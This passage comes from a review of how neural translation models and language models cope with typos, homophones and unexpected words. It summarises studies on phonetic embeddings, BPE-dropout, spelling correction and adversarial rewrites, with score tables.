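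Typing and speech recognition often produce such errors, because many Chinese words sound alike. The researchers therefore gave each word a second embedding based on its pronunciation, and combined the two:

$$e = (1-\beta)\,e_{\text{text}} + \beta\,e_{\text{sound}}$$

They ignored tones, so *yǒu* and *yòu* have the same sound embedding. Everything after the embedding layer kept its original design. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.95, which gives sound 19 times the weight of text. They also tried adding training sentences in which homophones replaced some of the words:

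| Model | Clean text | 20% homophone noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 45.97 | 37.11 | 19% |
| With sound embeddings | 48.91 | 42.66 | 13% |
| With noisy training data | 43.94 | 41.33 | 6% |
| With both | 48.06 | 46.47 | 3% |

Changing the embeddings reduced the loss by about a third, so the embedding layer matters. But training on noisy data reduced it by more than two thirds without any change to the model's design. The model can learn to handle an error after it has entered, although the training may also have moved the embeddings of homophones closer together.

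With $\beta = 0.95$, only 5% of the difference between the text embeddings of two perfect homophones reaches the encoder. If text embeddings kept their usual length, the two words would be 20 times closer than before, yet the damage fell by only a third. Either the text embeddings grew during training to compensate, or the later layers learned to respond strongly to a small difference. Liu, Ma and colleagues don't report the embedding lengths, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

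A translation model needs some of this sensitivity because about 55% of the Chinese words in the training data have homophones that it must tell apart. Setting $\beta = 1$ makes perfect homophones identical, so they can't cause errors, but BLEU on clean text drops from 48.91 to 45.6. The best setting keeps a small part of the signal that makes the model vulnerable.

### Varying how words are split

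If typos harm translation because they break words into unfamiliar tokens, training on unusual splits should help. Subword regularisation does this by varying how each word is split during training. One version, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, usually 10% of them. The model then sees a word like *unrelated* sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces, but always spelled correctly. The SentencePiece toolkit includes another version.

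Niu and colleagues compared both with ordinary byte pair encoding in eight translation directions. None of the three methods was consistently best on clean text. But when they misspelled 10% of the words, BPE-dropout did best in every direction and ordinary encoding did worst. BPE-dropout lowered the relative loss from 26% to 16% for English to German, and from 13–26% to 9–16% across all eight directions.

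The BPE-dropout results are some of the clearest evidence for any single cause. Scores on clean text hardly changed, so the improvement can't be a by-product of better translation in general. The training data also contained no added typos. BPE-dropout helped with changed capital letters too, which lowered the English–German model's score by 12% instead of 20%. Typos and changed capitals have little in common except that both can cause familiar words to be split in unfamiliar ways.

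Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed the result on larger datasets. They measured quality with BLEURT, a trained score similar to COMET. In translation from English into three other languages, BPE-dropout reduced the average quality loss from misspellings by about a third but slightly lowered BLEU on clean text.

Unfamiliar splits explain only part of the problem, since more than half of the loss usually remained after training with BPE-dropout. BPE-dropout also gave no consistent benefit on real user-generated text. For French–English comments, the models scored 45.84 both with and without it. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already contain the most common real misspellings, which would leave little for the method to improve.

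### Robustness or better translation in general

Many of these remedies also raise scores on clean text. Perturbing the training data makes it harder for a model to fit its examples too closely, an effect called regularisation. A higher score on noisy text may therefore mean only that the model translates better in general.

In French–English translation, Xu and colleagues' method gained 1.0 and 1.4 BLEU on two news test sets, and 1.3 and 1.1 on two social media sets. Unlike the Chinese results, these gains don't suggest that the method helps more with noisy text.

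Regularisation should matter less when there is more data, and Guo and colleagues found this. Randomly setting embeddings to zero during training raised BLEU on clean text by 0.97 with about 0.6 million sentence pairs, by 0.68 with 4.5 million and by 0.22 with over 20 million. The datasets also differ in language, so size may not be the only reason the gains shrank.

But regularisation can't explain everything, because sometimes quality on clean text improves while robustness gets worse, or the reverse. Hsu and colleagues tested back-translation, which adds training pairs whose source side is a machine translation of real text in the target language. For translation out of English, it raised BLEU on clean text from 25.12 to 25.96, but misspellings then did slightly more harm.

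*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, a 2025 study of an ancient language, shows the reverse. It simulated damaged manuscripts by corrupting the text. When the test noise went from none to the maximum, models trained with little or no noise lost an average of around 20% of their score, while those trained with heavy noise lost 6%. But the models trained with heavy noise translated clean text less well, so the study recommends a medium level of training noise.

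### Whether the training noise has to match

Guo and colleagues attacked their models with several kinds of perturbation and concluded that a model is robust only to the kinds it has trained on. If this were always true, we could learn little about causes from retraining, because models could learn to handle almost any familiar error, whatever the source of the difficulty.

Much of the other evidence is consistent with this. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on replaced words cut the relative loss from replacements by 19 points, but cut the relative losses from deletions and swaps by only three or four. Issam and colleagues tested their models on the same type of grammatical error they had used for fine-tuning.

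However, BPE-dropout helps with typos that the model has never seen. Takase and Kiyono tested models on input with words replaced at random, yet training on random replacements helped much less than training on similar words. The reason is unclear. Remedies that work on unfamiliar noise are more informative about the causes, because they must have changed something that several kinds of error share.

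### Consistency without perturbed sentences

Pseudo-label training makes translations more stable without altering the source sentences. A first model translates the source side of the training data, and a second model learns from both these translations and the human ones. Human translations of similar phrases vary widely, while a model's are more uniform.

Hsu and colleagues found that this retraining raised consistency on misspelled sentences from 66 to 70 for translation out of English, meaning that the retrained model changed its wording less often when the input contained a typo. On average, typos still reduced translation quality by just as much. Part of the instability therefore comes from the variety of acceptable translations in the training data, which leaves the model with several nearly equal options.

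A test without typos supports this. Hsu and colleagues trained the same English–German model twice, changing only the random starting values. Most translations differed between the two versions, even though the source sentences were the same. Only 14% were identical, or 28% with pseudo-label training.

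## Why newer translation models are less sensitive to typos

Researchers trained the models in those experiments to be more robust, but some newer models handle typos far better than older ones without such training. Peters and Martins compared OPUS, NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5, whose tokenizers react to typos in different ways. The OPUS models have 74 to 235 million parameters, far fewer than NLLB or Tower. OPUS, NLLB and Tower use no technique designed specifically for robustness, and the training of GPT-3.5 is not public.

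Peters and Martins translated clean test sentences between English and German, French, Korean or Portuguese, in both directions. They added typos to between 10% and 100% of the words, one per word. The typos were of the same four types as in their tokenizer measurements: swapping letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter and hitting a neighbouring key.

### The loss when every word has a typo

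Let $D(p)$ be the change in a model's COMET score when a share $p$ of the words contains a typo. Peters and Martins fitted a straight line through the origin, $D(p) \approx s\,p$. The standard least-squares estimate is

$$s = \frac{\sum_p p\,D(p)}{\sum_p p^2}$$

They call $s$ the COMET-slope. It estimates how many COMET points the score would change by if every word contained a typo, so a robust model has a slope close to zero. For English to German, the results were:

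| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET on clean text | 84.61 | 87.82 | 88.21 | 88.52 |
| Slope, letters swapped | −73.61 | −22.45 | −19.42 | −3.89 |
| Slope, letter deleted | −69.40 | −22.13 | −18.42 | −6.59 |
| Slope, letter doubled | −56.35 | −3.73 | −3.21 | −1.14 |
| Slope, neighbouring key | −74.13 | −26.20 | −28.64 | −8.19 |

Typos lowered OPUS's score more than any other model's in all 32 combinations of translation direction and typo type. From German to English, OPUS scored only 1.4 points below GPT-3.5 on clean sentences, but swapping letters in every word would lower its score by an estimated 66 points and GPT-3.5's by only four.

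GPT-3.5 was much weaker on misspelled Korean. Its slope for swaps was −20.89 from Korean to English, close to NLLB's, but between −3.76 and −6.78 in the other seven directions.

The slope mostly reflects very noisy text, with far more typos than most people make. If the share of words with typos rose in steps of 10% between tests, the tests with typos in at least half the words carry 92% of the weight in the estimate. If the losses follow a straight line, typos in 10% of the words would lower the English–German score by about seven points for OPUS, two for NLLB and Tower, and less than half a point for GPT-3.5.

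A robust model's mistakes may be harder to notice. When Peters and Martins added more letter swaps to French sentences, NLLB and GPT-3.5 still produced fluent English. NLLB's translations got worse, but a reader who saw only the English would have had little sign of it.

### Social media text

Peters and Martins also tested the models on Reddit posts that have professional translations. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.51 and GPT-3.5 scored 81.33. This gap of 3.8 points was larger than the 1.1-point gap on the clean test sentences.

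Typos probably explain no more than about half of that increase. By an earlier estimate, 2.2% of the English words in these posts are misspelled. If these misspellings did as much harm as the artificial typos, they would lower OPUS's score by about 1.4 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. Slang and informal style may account for much of the rest. Fine-tuning on other Reddit posts raised OPUS to 79.37 and NLLB from 79.20 to 80.85, slightly above Tower's 80.65.

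A second collection isolates the effect of the noise better, because it pairs posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people had cleaned up by hand. The corrections affected about 7% of the English words and 9% of the German ones. The collection has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins compared each model's translations of the two versions. They measured the similarity of the wording with BLEU, and used a model that rates translations without a reference to estimate the loss of quality:

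| | English–German: BLEU | Quality lost | German–English: BLEU | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 82.1 | 6.54 | 75.4 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 86.1 | 2.73 | 75.8 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 87.3 | 1.74 | 74.6 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.1 | 1.15 | 83.1 | 1.32 |

From German to English, Tower, the newer model, changed its wording slightly more than OPUS did but lost only about half as much quality. From Spanish to English, Tower was also no more stable than OPUS, but its changes did less harm.

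### Correcting the source first

If typos cause the damage, correcting them before translation should remove most of it. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English sentences. One was JamSpell, a fast spell-checker that considers three words at a time. The other was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the language model mT5 that they trained to correct spelling.

When at least half the words had typos, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS's English–French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without. The strong models apparently already handle most of the typos that the corrector fixes, so the corrector helps them little, and its mistakes can make their translations worse.

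The mT5 corrector is itself a Transformer that reads subwords. When every word had swapped letters, it raised the text's similarity to the original from 40 to 86 on chrF, a character-based score. Broken tokens therefore still contain enough information for a Transformer to recover most words, if it has been trained to do so.

On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered every model's average score by at least one point. With Tower as the translator, the mT5 corrector improved 29% of the English–French translations and made 35% worse. These posts contain few spelling errors, and the correctors were trained on other kinds of text, so they presumably often changed words that were already right.

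### Size and the number of languages

OPUS, NLLB and Tower all have an embedding layer, attention and a stack of layers, so these parts alone can't explain why OPUS is so sensitive. Depth is a particularly poor explanation, because Tower has the 32 layers of Llama 2, while the original Transformer has six in its encoder and six in its decoder. The shared parts may still be necessary for the sensitivity, but something else must determine how strong it is.

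Size could explain the difference, since NLLB has at least 14 times as many parameters as any of the OPUS models. The number of languages could too, since only the OPUS models are limited to one pair. To test both explanations, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French letter swaps with three more models. The version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the larger one. But M2M, which has 1.2 billion parameters and covers 100 languages, was almost as sensitive to the swaps as OPUS, so neither a billion parameters nor a hundred languages is enough to make a model robust.

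Size may still help. The smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, was less robust than the other two, but it was also trained differently, to imitate a much larger model (distillation). *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Supryadi, Pan and Xiong, 2024) compared two NLLB models of 1.3 billion parameters, one of them distilled, on 1,001 noisy Indonesian tweets. Human evaluators gave the Chinese translations an average quality score of 5.54 for the distilled model and 10.70 for the other. Training can evidently matter a lot at the same size, but without clean versions of the tweets, the gap may reflect general translation quality rather than robustness.

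Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open language models in 12 languages. They imitated human typing errors, for example by swapping two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. They averaged the results of the instruction-tuned models over translation, comprehension, reasoning and knowledge tasks. With typos in 10% of the words, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lost 9.9% of its score, the four-billion version lost 5.7% and the 12-billion version lost 3.7%.

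The percentage loss fell with size mainly because the larger models scored higher on clean text. The loss in points hardly changed. The scores with typos and the percentages imply that the three models lost about 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3 points. The OLMo 2 models show the same pattern, and the Qwen 3 models show no steady improvement with size even in percentages.

Robustness that a multilingual model learns in one language could spread to the others. Supryadi and colleagues cite *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) as finding that this can happen. But the model must first learn to handle noise in at least one language, and M2M apparently didn't learn enough.

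### Tokenizers and training data

The tokenizer is also unlikely to be the main explanation. Neighbouring-key typos add about one token per English word for both Tower and GPT-3.5, but in English-to-German translation they lower Tower's COMET score by more than three times as much as GPT-3.5's.

The amount of training text in the source language fits the results better. Tower is based on Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text. Its slopes for letter swaps lie between −17 and −19 when the typos are in English and between −26 and −29 when they are in the other languages, although the model's size, architecture and tokenizer are the same. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that translation from English withstood typos better than translation into English, especially when the other language had little training data or a non-Latin script. But the target language and the way the tokenizer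 splits words change along with the source language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

More training data didn't reduce the loss in translation quality from misspellings in experiments by Provilkov and colleagues. The kind of text may matter more than the amount. Large collections of web text contain many typos, and a model trained to predict the text around them may learn what the writers meant.

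The evidence that familiarity with real errors makes models less sensitive to them is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that models generally coped better with their imitation of human typos than with random ones, and suggested that the models had already seen similar errors. They also tested a Gemma model with four billion parameters on changes from Wikipedia's edit history. With 70% of the words changed, its translation score was 29.7 for imitated typos, 24.2 for random typos and 22.5 for the Wikipedia changes. If familiarity with real errors protected the model, the Wikipedia changes should not have done the most harm. However, some of them replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would lower the score even if the model had often seen the change before.

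The later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions doesn't seem to make it less sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that this training improved results on clean text, but typos often lowered the models' results by as much as before, or more. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the drop either.

Differences in training data could explain why NLLB is robust and M2M is not, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Peters and Martins leave the cause open. A direct test would be to train two identical models, one on the original text and the other on the same text with its misspellings corrected. No one appears to have run this experiment on translation models.

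### Correct but unexpected words

A model scores better on typo tests, as on tests with replaced words, if it treats anything odd as a mistake. Good results on typos therefore don't show that the model handles a changed but correctly spelled word well.

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, provide a test of word replacements that includes recent language models. They changed exactly two words in each of 200 English texts, which averaged 17 words. In one version, they inserted random common words. In another, they had a language model choose replacements that would make the text harder to translate. They scored the translations from 0 to 1 with xCOMET, a relative of COMET that they used without reference translations:

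| Model and target language | Original | Two random words | Two chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, German | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, German | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, German | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| NLLB, Czech | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Czech | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Czech | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The two language models' scores fell much less than NLLB's, so the improvement isn't limited to typos. But NLLB did badly here even though it is fairly robust to typos. Two random words lowered its German score by 0.21, or 21 points on a scale of 100. According to its COMET-slopes, typos in the same share of words would lower the score by at most about three points.

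This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the scores aren't equivalent and random words often turn a sentence into nonsense. A scoring model may give a faithful translation of nonsense a low score. Human ratings suggest that this happened with the chosen words too. Those words lowered NLLB's xCOMET score from 0.90 to 0.77, averaged over five target languages. But when annotators rated NLLB's translations for a sample of 25 texts, they gave translations of the edited versions 3.9 out of 5 and translations of the originals 3.8.

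Kalikman and colleagues also searched for harmful replacements, usually of one to three words. One search produced "it was my cable to assist you today", presumably in place of "my pleasure". NLLB translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram". In another sentence, the search inserted "run" before "interests of our athletes", and NLLB left the word out of its German translation. A reader might also take "run" for a slip, so leaving it out may be a reasonable guess.

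Even the best models can be insensitive to a word that should change the translation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and "men's" shows that these nurses are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the female word.

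Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.9% of the 911 examples that Zouhar and colleagues selected for evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 31.9% and NLLB passed 2.1%. These rates don't describe ordinary text, because contributors could submit an example only if at most two of about ten systems translated it acceptably. When the researchers also gave language models the rules for judging each translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some rules reveal the answer, but the models could usually write an acceptable translation when told what to look out for.

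Rewriting whole sentences can also make correct English much harder to translate. For *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce such rewrites, rewarding it for lowering estimated translation quality while keeping the text grammatical and close to the original meaning. It turned a sentence about Meghan rebranding herself into one that begins "Meghan's gone all high-end hip". Human ratings of NLLB's German translations fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while ratings of the English grammar fell by less than three points. The researchers tested only NLLB and OPUS models, and the rewrites change far more than one word, so the results don't show how a small edit affects current language models.

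Developers still work on handling noisy input. Software that reads text from images often misreads characters, so Tencent trained *Hy-MT3* to correct such errors from context. Tencent reports that the model translates text in images better than other models of comparable size.

No study appears to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' synonym test on a current language model, so it is unknown how often such a model still changes the rest of a translation when a writer replaces a word with a synonym.
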